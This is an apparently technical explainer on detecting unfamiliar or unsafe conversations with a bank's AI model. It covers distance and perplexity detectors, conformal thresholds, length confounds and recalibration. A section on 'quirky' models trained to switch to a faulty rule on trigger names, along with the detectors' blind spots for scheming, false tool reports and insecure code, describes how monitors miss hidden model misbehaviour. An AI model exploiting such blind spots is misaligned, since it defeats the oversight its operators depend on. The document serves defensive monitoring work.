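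Feng and colleagues tested four detectors. The Mahalanobis score uses the last token's vector in the final layer of the fine-tuned classifier. The perplexity score comes from a second model, fine-tuned to predict safe conversations. The third is an ensemble of five classifiers that takes the highest of their scores. It lowered the average across the eight sets to 37.1%, because the five classifiers usually agreed. The fourth is an instruction-tuned model's rating of its own uncertainty about whether a conversation was acceptable. Adding this rating to the classifier gave 41.2%.

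They combined the scores with a weighted sum, giving the distance score the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on known harms. This avoids tuning on the new failures, but it works only if known harms are also somewhat unusual. In the Gaussian example, the rule would give a weight of zero if known harms left the distance unchanged, and about 0.53 if they raised it by 1.

The gain also depends on the false-alarm rate. In a separate breakdown, adding both detectors raised the eight-set average by only 1.8 points at a rate of 0.5%, but by 6.1 points at 2%. The classifier alone caught 44.1% at 2%, so doubling the rate from 1% to 2% helped nearly as much as adding both detectors at 1%. These comparisons are also somewhat noisy, since a 1% rate means only about 22 false alarms among the 2,160 safe test conversations.

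Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance have different strengths. Average perplexity is high for a sycophantic reply, which has many surprising words, but lower for a false report about a tool, where the few surprising words are averaged with the rest of the conversation. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a 32-billion-parameter classifier and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The distance score gave the largest relative gains on test sets that lay away from that line. These relative gains can be misleading, since the gain on insecure code was infinite only because recall started at 0%, and it rose to just 3.2%.

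### The classifier twenty times larger

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with both detectors averaged 36.7% over the eight sets, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter classifier alone (36.0%). The perplexity score requires a second small model, but the two small models together are about a tenth of the large one's size. With Mahalanobis distance alone, which reuses the classifier's activations, the small classifier reached 34.1%.

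The result did not hold for Gemma 2. The smallest Gemma classifier averaged 34.8% with both detectors, while one about 14 times larger averaged 40.4% without them. Adding both detectors to the larger classifier raised its recall by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that the larger classifier's training settings were poor, since they used the same settings for every size.

More varied training data may help more than either detector. Feng and colleagues also trained the Gemma 2 9B classifier on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each failure. Average recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier with both detectors. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but on insecure code it was still only 1.9%. Some of the improvement comes from similarities between test sets, such as the two about tools, and they conclude that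 diverse training data alone is not reliable. Even so, a bank that can label a new kind of failure should add it to the training data before relying on distance to catch similar ones. Commercial classifiers have also trained on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's, so adding a distance score to one of them may help less.

### Modelling safe text only

*Trust The Typical* replaces the safety classifier with a detector that needs no harmful examples. Its reference set has about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction collections. The vectors come from three separate sentence-embedding models, so the method doesn't use the chatbot's hidden states.

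For each of three embedding models, the detector computes four numbers based on nearest neighbours. For the first two, it draws a ball around each reference prompt, reaching to that prompt's $k$-th nearest reference prompt, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test, and counts the reference prompts inside. A one-class model then learns which combinations of the twelve numbers are typical of safe prompts.

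On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the version with a one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.963 to 0.994. It did less well on harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.958 on AdvBench, 0.862 on JailbreakBench, 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest, which includes safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. DuoGuard, a small safety classifier, did much better on BeaverTails (0.853) and XSTest (0.842) but worse on all six toxicity collections (0.789 to 0.895). These opposite strengths are a good reason to combine the two approaches, and the paper recommends pairing its detector with a method that reasons about intent.

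The neighbourhood features matter a lot, because plain Mahalanobis distance on one of the embedding models scored below 0.5 on five of six collections of harmful requests. But two of the four features depend on the other prompts in the test batch. When the detector caught 95% of harmful prompts, it flagged 0.1–1.6% of safe ones with all four features and 21–35% without those two, on the four collections tested. The bank's assistant receives prompts one at a time, and most are harmless, so the lower rates may not hold there.

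Similar caution applies to the multilingual results. AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one benchmark, but the safe prompts came from a different source, OpenAssistant, so a detector that responded to a prompt's source or language could also score well. Harmless prompts in the same language and style as the unsafe ones would be a better comparison.

No method did much better than guessing when the paper used preferred replies from HH-RLHF as the safe texts and rejected replies as the harmful ones. These replies often differ by little more than a phrase. The detector reached 0.98 on 46 harmful prompts that an attack had disguised as ordinary questions, but the safe prompts in that test all came from one instruction collection, so differences in style may have helped the detector.

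### Latent prototypes for safe and unsafe prompts

A third approach uses the chatbot's own hidden states and prompts labeled safe or unsafe. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) takes the last token's vector at every layer and computes one mean for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones, with a shared covariance matrix. At each layer, it converts the two Mahalanobis distances into a probability of harm. A weighted sum then combines the layers, and a penalty on the weights sets many to zero.

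| Method | Text it scores | Source of the vectors | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOD's classifier with Mahalanobis distance | Whole conversation | Final layer of the safety classifier | Safe and unsafe for the classifier, safe only for the distance |
| Typicality detector | Usually the prompt | Three sentence-embedding models | Safe only |
| Latent prototypes | Prompt | Several layers of the chatbot | Safe and unsafe |

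The method uses two means and one covariance matrix, so its boundary at each layer is the same as a linear probe's. It therefore measures whether a prompt is closer to known safe or known unsafe prompts, and a prompt far from both can still count as safe.

The average F1 score over eight collections of harmful prompts was 90.2 with OLMo 2 7B, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the best separate classifier tested. With Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of similar size, it was 86.0 to 88.3, below WildGuard. Two of the eight contain no safe prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. However, the OLMo version flagged only 0.8% of ordinary questions and instructions.

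Mahalanobis distance contributed more than using several layers. In Llama, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance at the last layer raised F1 from 77.2 to 86.3, and adding other layers raised it to 88.3. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the OLMo version on Aegis instead of the larger WildGuardMix collection, its average dropped from 90.2 to 82.5.

When used as a filter that returns a fixed refusal, the method reduced the share of harmful prompts to which Llama gave a harmful reply from 36.2% to 15.5%, but raised refusals of safe prompts from 2.5% to 5.9%. For a bank that already runs an open model and has about a thousand labelled prompts, this is a cheap alternative to a separate classifier.

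### Models that switch to a faulty rule

A model's output can also be wrong without looking unsafe. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it named a character from another. The detector's reference set contained only easy questions with characters from the first group. In the test, the detector had to identify which prompts triggered the faulty rule among harder questions with new names from both groups.

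The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations, averaged over layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.812 | Model did not learn the faulty rule |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.532 |

When Johnston and colleagues combined the scores from Llama's layers, performance was 1.000 on all three arithmetic tasks. Llama also learned to switch rules on city populations and sentiment, but there the distance score performed close to chance. The average over tasks was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. With only two models, it's unclear whether more capable models are generally harder to monitor.

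In an earlier version of the test, one name always signalled the correct rule and another the faulty one. Using more names made detection harder on most tasks, so the detectors had partly been responding to the name. The detectors also performed slightly worse on the questions that matter most, where the two rules gave different answers. On Mistral, AUROC was 0.790 on those questions and 0.828 on the others.

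Most other scores based on activations separated prompts in much the same way as Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the reference set is around a prompt with how crowded it is around the prompt's neighbours. It did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance, with an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, but the two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Another score used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features, and counted how many of a prompt's active features had never been active on the reference set. Its AUROC was 0.737 on Llama, and its correlation with Mahalanobis distance was 0.99.

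Attribution features, which estimate how much each attention head affects the choice between "yes" and "no", were more distinct. On Mistral's logical-inference questions, they reached 0.825 with the local outlier factor, compared with 0.549 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. But on Llama they averaged only 0.730, and simply adding them to the activations didn't improve the results.

Using unlabelled test prompts also helped. A score based on directions in which those prompts vary unusually averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Anomalous prompts were common in these tests, so the advantage could be smaller in real traffic, where they are rare.

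### Harmless strangers and ordinary-looking harm

A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate can be expected to keep that rate only on conversations like those used to set it. On MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations, the classifier alone raised no false alarms. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9% of them, compared with 98.4% for Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 harmless conversations a month, of which 2,000 are in a language missing from the reference set. If the MOOD rates apply, the classifier alone raises 980 false alarms. Adding perplexity brings the total to about 1,200. Adding Mahalanobis distance instead brings it to about 2,950, two thirds of them from conversations in the missing language. Adding examples in that language to the reference set fixes most of the problem, but someone has to notice it first. Perplexity gave most of the improvement in recall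 with far fewer false alarms, so it may be the better first addition for a bank with varied customers.

A distance score can also make the opposite error and miss harm expressed in ordinary language. Tint's *PROOD* notes that existing detectors often struggle with prompts that look harmless or whose danger depends on context, and proposes scoring the prompt together with the response. That may help, but MOOD's detectors also received the response and still missed nearly all the insecure code. For some failures, a direct check is much more reliable than either score. For example, if the assistant says a payment went through, the bank can compare the reply with the payment system's record.

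## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A distance is a number rather than the yes or no that a payment record gives, so the bank needs a threshold to act on it. The bank can set this threshold using only ordinary prompts, but it also needs labelled unfamiliar prompts to find out whether the detector is worth using.

### Separate prompts and a fixed direction

The bank should divide its ordinary prompts into three sets, with no customer in more than one, and work in this order:

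1. Fit the detector on the first set, and settle the layer, the template and every other option.
2. Write down which direction of the score counts as unfamiliar. For a distance, larger values do.
3. Score the second set, the calibration prompts, and derive the threshold from these scores.
4. Score the third set and the labelled unfamiliar prompts, with everything else fixed.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests detectors for assistants with a limited scope, uses 70% of the familiar prompts for fitting, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. With 2,000 prompts, that leaves 200 for calibration and 400 for testing. The fitting prompts can't be reused for calibration because their distances are smaller than those of new prompts. If the bank uses unfamiliar examples to choose a layer, it should test on unfamiliar prompts from a different source.

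Skipping step 2 can make a useless detector look good. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so anyone who picks the better direction after seeing the test labels will never report an AUROC below 0.5. On Saghir's four development tasks, the average AUROC was 0.628 with the direction fixed and 0.721 when the labels were used to choose the direction for each task. Choosing the direction on a separate labelled set is legitimate, but the detector then needs examples of bad prompts.

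### The conformal p-value

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the distances of the calibration prompts. The conformal p-value of a new prompt $z$, in the form that *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies to specialised language models, is

$$p(z) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(z)\}}{n+1}.$$

The count is the number of calibration prompts at least as far out as the new one, and the 1 in the numerator stands for the new prompt. The bank flags the prompt if $p(z)$ is at or below $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate it will tolerate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write the formula for scores that are small for outliers. Distances are large for outliers, so using their version unchanged would flag the most ordinary prompts.

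With 200 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, a new prompt is flagged if at most nine calibration scores equal or exceed its score, so the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score. For a rate of 1%, it is the second-highest. A rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 calibration prompts.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that if the new prompt is familiar, all orderings of the $n+1$ scores are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so it lands in the top ten with probability 10/201, or 4.98%. Independent prompts from the same stream of customers satisfy this condition. The scores don't have to be Gaussian, and the covariance estimate doesn't have to be accurate. A poor estimate makes the detector miss more unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't raise the false-alarm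 rate.

This rate is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, but the bank has only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result for the distribution of the false-alarm rate from a single set. If $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$. With a 5% target and 200 calibration prompts, nine sets in ten give a true rate between about 2.7% and 7.7%. With 2,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 4.2% and 5.8%. When Li and colleagues set thresholds for a linear probe with a 5% target, the false-alarm rates on held-out familiar prompts ranged from 1.1% to 8.6% across five datasets.

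A bank that needs more certainty can raise the p-values using adjustments from Bates and colleagues, which hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration prompts, one of these adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer prompts.

Unfamiliar prompts left in the calibration set usually have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of the 200 calibration prompts are transfer requests and all score higher than the familiar prompts. At the 5% setting, a new transfer request is flagged only if it scores among the top ten of the 21 transfer requests, so the detector catches about 48% of new ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) points out that outliers that score lower than familiar prompts can instead lower the threshold and raise the false-alarm rate above its target.

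### What a correct threshold cannot fix

A conformal threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't make a weak detector stronger. *ConformalGuard* (2026) shows this for language models used as classifiers, with a target of 1% false alarms. GPT-4o's scores took only 11 different values, and no threshold between them gave a false alarm rate close to 1%. The conformal threshold gave 0.1% instead, and recall fell from 0.887 to 0.564. This problem is rare with distances, which seldom tie, but it would arise if a model rated its own uncertainty on a ten-point scale.

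The table shows how Mahalanobis distance fared in Li and colleagues' tests with a conformal threshold set for 5% false alarms.

| Familiar prompts | Test prompts | AUROC | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Logical-inference exercises | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests (CLINC150) | Banking requests | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds | 0.70 | 18% |
| The same 38 kinds | Paraphrases of familiar requests | 1.00 | 100% |
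| Film-review sentences | More film-review sentences | 0.50 | 5% |

In the last row, where the condition holds, the threshold works. In the first row, the detector caught nothing despite an AUROC of 0.84. This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the threshold uses only the top end. For example, if every exercise had the same score as the post at the 84th percentile, AUROC would be 0.84, but no exercise would be among the top 5%.

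The two rows on banking are the most worrying for a real assistant. The detector let through 82% of the unsupported requests and rejected every supported request that Qwen 2.5 14B had reworded. Nearest-neighbour distance also rejected 73% of these reworded requests. They kept the customer's intent but weren't exchangeable with the calibration prompts. A bank could have the same problem if its customers started using an AI model to write their messages, so it should include some reworded prompts in both the reference set and the calibration set.

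### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce more false alarms than correct flags if unfamiliar prompts are rare. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 prompts, including 500 near unfamiliar ones, such as transfer requests. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 475 of the 9,500 familiar prompts. The first two rows use the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance for the frozen 7B and 65B models in Liu and colleagues' banking test.

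| Detector | Unfamiliar prompts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 of 56.8% | 216 | 475 | 31% |
| FPR95 of 25.5% | 373 | 475 | 44% |
| Catches every unfamiliar prompt | 500 | 475 | 51% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is unfamiliar and the detector catches a share $r$ of them, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

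If only 1% of 10,000 prompts were unfamiliar, the first detector would catch 43 of the 100 unfamiliar prompts and wrongly flag 495 familiar ones, so 8% of its flags would be right. A p-value of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that a flagged prompt has a 95% chance of being unfamiliar.

The first detector still lowers the share of unfamiliar prompts among those the bank accepts from 5% to about 3%. Whether that justifies 475 false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. Asking the customer to rephrase does little harm, but refusing outright would lose the bank goodwill for a modest gain. A lower false-alarm rate would improve the share of correct flags if the detector still caught enough unfamiliar prompts. The bank has to measure this itself because FPR95 describes only one point on the curve.

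If staff review flags in batches, the bank can directly control the share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, works with conformal p-values. For a batch of $m$ prompts and a tolerated share $q$ of false flags, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the prompts with the $k$ smallest p-values. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

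This procedure needs many calibration prompts. In a batch of 10,000 with $q$ at 10%, it can flag $k$ prompts only if each has a p-value of at most $k/100{,}000$. With 200 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 498 prompts in the batch score above every calibration prompt. About 47 familiar prompts would do so by chance, so about 450 of the 500 unfamiliar prompts would also have to. With 10,000 calibration prompts, it could be enough for ten prompts in the batch to score above them all.

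### Length can pass for unfamiliarity

The catch rates in such calculations come from test sets, which can exaggerate them if the unfamiliar prompts are longer or shorter than the familiar ones. Saghir measured this effect on ordinary and bad texts in four tasks, mainly with Qwen3-0.6B. He used two scores. The first adapts a hallucination detector called D²HScore. It combines how widely a text's token vectors scatter with how far their attention-weighted average moves between layers. The second is the Mahalanobis distance on his nine layer-to-layer features.

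He compared each score before and after matching the texts by length. To match them, he pooled the good and bad texts, split them into about ten bins by token count, and drew equal numbers of good and bad texts from every bin that contained both. He then computed AUROC on all the selected texts together and averaged it over five random draws.

| Bad texts | Average length relative to ordinary texts | D²HScore, before and after matching | Mahalanobis distance, before and after |
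|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2.3 times | 0.919, 0.530 | 0.828, 0.848 |
| Jailbreaks | 3.3 times | 0.836, 0.455 | 0.765, 0.850 |
| Toxic chat messages | 2.3 times | 0.678, 0.504 | 0.419, 0.420 |
| Hate speech | 1.0 times | 0.551, 0.514 | 0.379, 0.395 |

D²HScore appeared to detect spam almost perfectly, but among texts of similar length it was hardly better than guessing. Differences in length can also hide a real signal. A third score measures how much a text's distance from the reference set fluctuates between layers, and its performance on spam rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after the texts were matched for length.

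Matching by length left only 118 spam and ordinary messages, 30% of the valid ones, and the matched result describes only the lengths at which both kinds occur. If nearly all of the bank's unfamiliar prompts are long, the unmatched figure is closer to what the bank will see in practice, but the bank could get the same result by counting tokens.

The easiest check is to use the token count itself as the score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do, or better. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests whether length could explain the results of a probe that recognises dubious claims about research methods, because those claims were shorter than the plausible ones. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.81. A regression then identified the direction in the hidden states associated with length. After that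 direction was removed, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.79 on other subject areas, down from 0.92, so it had learned much more than length. Removing a direction keeps every prompt in the test, but it removes only the linear effect of length.

### Useful features, backward distances

Length matching didn't help Mahalanobis distance on toxic messages or hate speech, where the distance scored below 0.5 before and after matching. To test whether the nine features lacked the information, Saghir trained a linear classifier on labelled development examples from both tasks and compared it with the distance on new, length-matched texts. On hate speech, the classifier scored 0.644 and the distance 0.444 (95% interval 0.405 to 0.492). On toxic messages, they scored 0.656 and 0.457, though the distance's interval, 0.374 to 0.540, includes 0.5.

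The features therefore contained some information about hate speech, but the distance tended to rank hateful texts as closer than ordinary ones. If that reversal extends to the top of the ranking, an operator who sent the farthest 5% to reviewers would be less likely to send a hateful message than an ordinary one. Reversing the score wouldn't match the classifier. Even a flexible function of the distance, trained on the same labels, reached only 0.547 on hate speech, because a distance discards the direction in which a text differs.

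### Centre shift plus spread

A group of texts can have its centre far from the reference mean and still have small distances. Let $\mu$ be the reference mean and $P$ the inverse covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis formula. Let $\nu$ be the centre of a group of texts and $C$ its covariance matrix. For a text $z$ in the group, write

$$z - \mu = (z - \nu) + (\nu - \mu).$$

The first part averages to zero over the group, so the cross terms vanish when the squared distance is expanded and averaged. This leaves

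$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu)^\top P (z-\mu)\right] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(PC).$$

The first term is the squared distance of the group's centre from the reference mean, and the second is the group's spread around that centre. This identity holds for any distribution with a finite covariance matrix.

Suppose the detector uses nine independent features, and ordinary texts have mean 0 and variance 1 in each. Their average squared distance from the mean is 9 × 1 = 9. Suppose the bad texts are centred one standard deviation away from that mean but have a variance of only 0.75 in each feature. Their average squared distance from the ordinary mean is 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75, so the detector scores them as more ordinary, on average, than the ordinary texts. If both groups are Gaussian, AUROC is about 0.42.

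For the bank, this could happen with a batch of nearly identical scam messages. Its ordinary prompts range from two-word questions to long complaints, so many of them lie far from the mean. The scam messages could all lie in a small region near the mean and score lower than most legitimate complaints. The bank can check for this risk by calculating both terms from a few dozen labelled examples of one kind of bad prompt.

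### What happens when the spread changes

To test this explanation, Saghir changed the spread of each bad group without moving its centre. He replaced every bad text's feature vector $z$ with

$$z' = \nu + a(z-\nu),$$

and chose $a$ so that the two groups had equal spread. In the nine-feature example, $a$ would be $\sqrt{1/0.75} \approx 1.15$, and the bad texts' average squared distance would rise from 7.75 to 10.

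The table's middle columns show the bad group's centre and spread terms minus the ordinary group's, for new texts matched by length.

| Bad texts | Difference in centre term | Difference in spread term | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Toxic online comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 | 0.488 |
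| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

In all five cases, the bad group's centre was farther out than the ordinary group's, but the first three bad groups were tight enough to outweigh this. Equalising the spread clearly raised AUROC for toxic messages and hate speech, which supports this explanation, although the new interval for hate speech still includes 0.5. Spam was more spread out than ordinary messages, so equalising removed part of what made it detectable.

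The toxic comments show that the explanation is incomplete. With equal spread, their average squared distance was higher than that of ordinary comments, but AUROC stayed slightly below 0.5. AUROC compares individual texts, so a few very distant ones can raise the average without changing many comparisons. The method also can't be used as a correction, because it requires the labels the detector is supposed to predict, and it may create vectors that no real text would produce.

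### Where the ranking did and did not reverse

Saghir fixed the features, score direction and sample sizes for the toxic comment test before extracting the test features. An earlier validation run had been inconclusive, with an AUROC of 0.478. A separate test with ironic tweets as the unfamiliar class also reversed, with an AUROC of 0.435, so the problem isn't confined to toxic language. The choice of model made little difference to the direction of the result. Across five models and four tasks, AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 cases.

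The score didn't clearly reverse on any of ten further collections. Five had an AUROC clearly above 0.5, including encyclopaedia topics at 0.792 and prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, at 0.711. The other five were inconclusive, including film reviews at 0.507. Reversal is therefore a risk to test for, but it shouldn't be expected from every kind of bad prompt.

The nine features are an unusual choice, and a simpler score often did better. Saghir averaged the final-layer vectors of each text and took the cosine distance to its ten nearest reference texts. This score beat the nine features on all six collections with unfamiliar topics or intents, including news topics (0.904 against 0.681) and banking requests (0.573 against 0.529), and also on spam (0.891 against 0.742). But on toxic messages it scored 0.302, a stronger reversal than the nine features' 0.457,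 so ordinary hidden-state vectors can also produce backward rankings.

The experiments cover models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters, and the results may differ in larger ones. They also don't show why toxic or ironic texts form tight groups. The cause could be the language, how researchers found texts for the collections, or the models. Some samples were small. For example, the jailbreak result on new texts is based on 18 texts per class after matching.

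### Errors at the same coverage

The bank cares about wrong answers, which AUROC doesn't count. The bank can measure them with selective prediction, in which a system answers only the prompts that pass a threshold. Coverage is the share of prompts the system answers.

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 test prompts and gets 100 wrong. If it declined 100 prompts at random, it would still get about 90 of the remaining 900 wrong, or 10%. If it instead declines the 100 prompts with the largest distances and gets 60 of the remaining 900 wrong, its error rate falls to 6.7%. The bank should also test declining the 100 prompts on which the model's own confidence is lowest, since confidence takes less compute than the distance and may work better.

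Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, show why methods have to be compared at equal coverage. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 12.6% when it answered everything. A single threshold on the model's confidence in its chosen option reduced this to 7.0%, and their method, which sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, reduced it to 1.8%. But the model answered only 48% of the questions with the separate thresholds, compared with 85% with the single one. When they tightened the single threshold so that the model answered equally few questions, it protected the worst-served group about as well as the separate thresholds did in five of six comparisons.

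Small samples can't establish a low error rate. To be 95% confident that the error rate on answered prompts is at most 10%, the bank needs at least 29 labelled answers, all of them correct, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. If any are wrong, it needs a larger sample.

### Recalibrating after a change

A threshold is specific to a model, template and mix of prompts. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for an error rate of at most 10%, then changed the template to ask for step-by-step reasoning. With the old threshold, the error rate on answered questions was 20.3%. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A template in a formal style had almost no effect, so the effect of a template change is hard to predict without testing it.

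A change in traffic can do the same. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, the single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, compared with 11% before the change. Part of the increase came from using the same confidence score to define hard questions, and the figure was 31% when another model's score was used instead. Salem and colleagues also recommend recalibrating whenever the numerical precision of the model's weights changes. These experiments used confidence scores, but a distance threshold depends just as much on the scores used to set it.

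To notice a change in traffic, the bank can monitor the share of prompts the detector flags. Li and colleagues use a running product that starts at 1. If the normal share is 5% and the bank wants to detect a rise to 30%, it multiplies the product by 0.30/0.05 = 6 for every flagged prompt and by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 for every accepted one. While the share stays at 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 1, so the product doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, even if the bank checks after every prompt.

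If the share jumps to 30%, the product reaches 100 after about 14 prompts. These factors would usually miss a rise to 10%. The bank could detect that rise with factors of 2 and 0.947, but it would need about 220 prompts. The bank should replace the 5% with its usual overall share of flags, since normal traffic includes some unfamiliar prompts. A single customer who sends the same odd request twenty times can set off the alarm, so it makes sense to count each customer once.

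### A test protocol

The bank should fix the direction and the threshold before running the following tests. The familiar test prompts should include paraphrases and prompts in every language the bank serves.

| Test | How to run it | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Length-matched AUROC | Draw equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar prompts from each of about ten length bins | AUROC falls close to 0.5 after matching, or is below 0.5, which means the ranking is backwards |
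| Near and far sets | Report AUROC and the share caught at the actual threshold separately for each set | The detector catches nearly all far prompts but only a fifth of the near ones, and an average hides this |
| Length-only baseline | Use the token count as the score, before and after matching | Before matching, it does as well as the detector. After matching, it is still far from 0.5, so the bins are too wide |
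| Simple text-embedding baseline | Average each prompt's token vectors and take the cosine distance to the ten nearest reference prompts | It does as well as the more complicated detector, which then has no reason to exist |
| Accuracy on answered prompts at fixed coverage | Answer the 90% of prompts with the smallest distances, and compare the errors with those on a random 90% and on the 90% with the highest model confidence | The error rate is no lower than with random refusals, or confidence gives fewer errors |
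| Recalibration check | After any change in the model, template or traffic, apply the old threshold to 400 new familiar prompts | With a 5% target and 200 calibration prompts, the detector flags more than about 35, when 20 would be normal |
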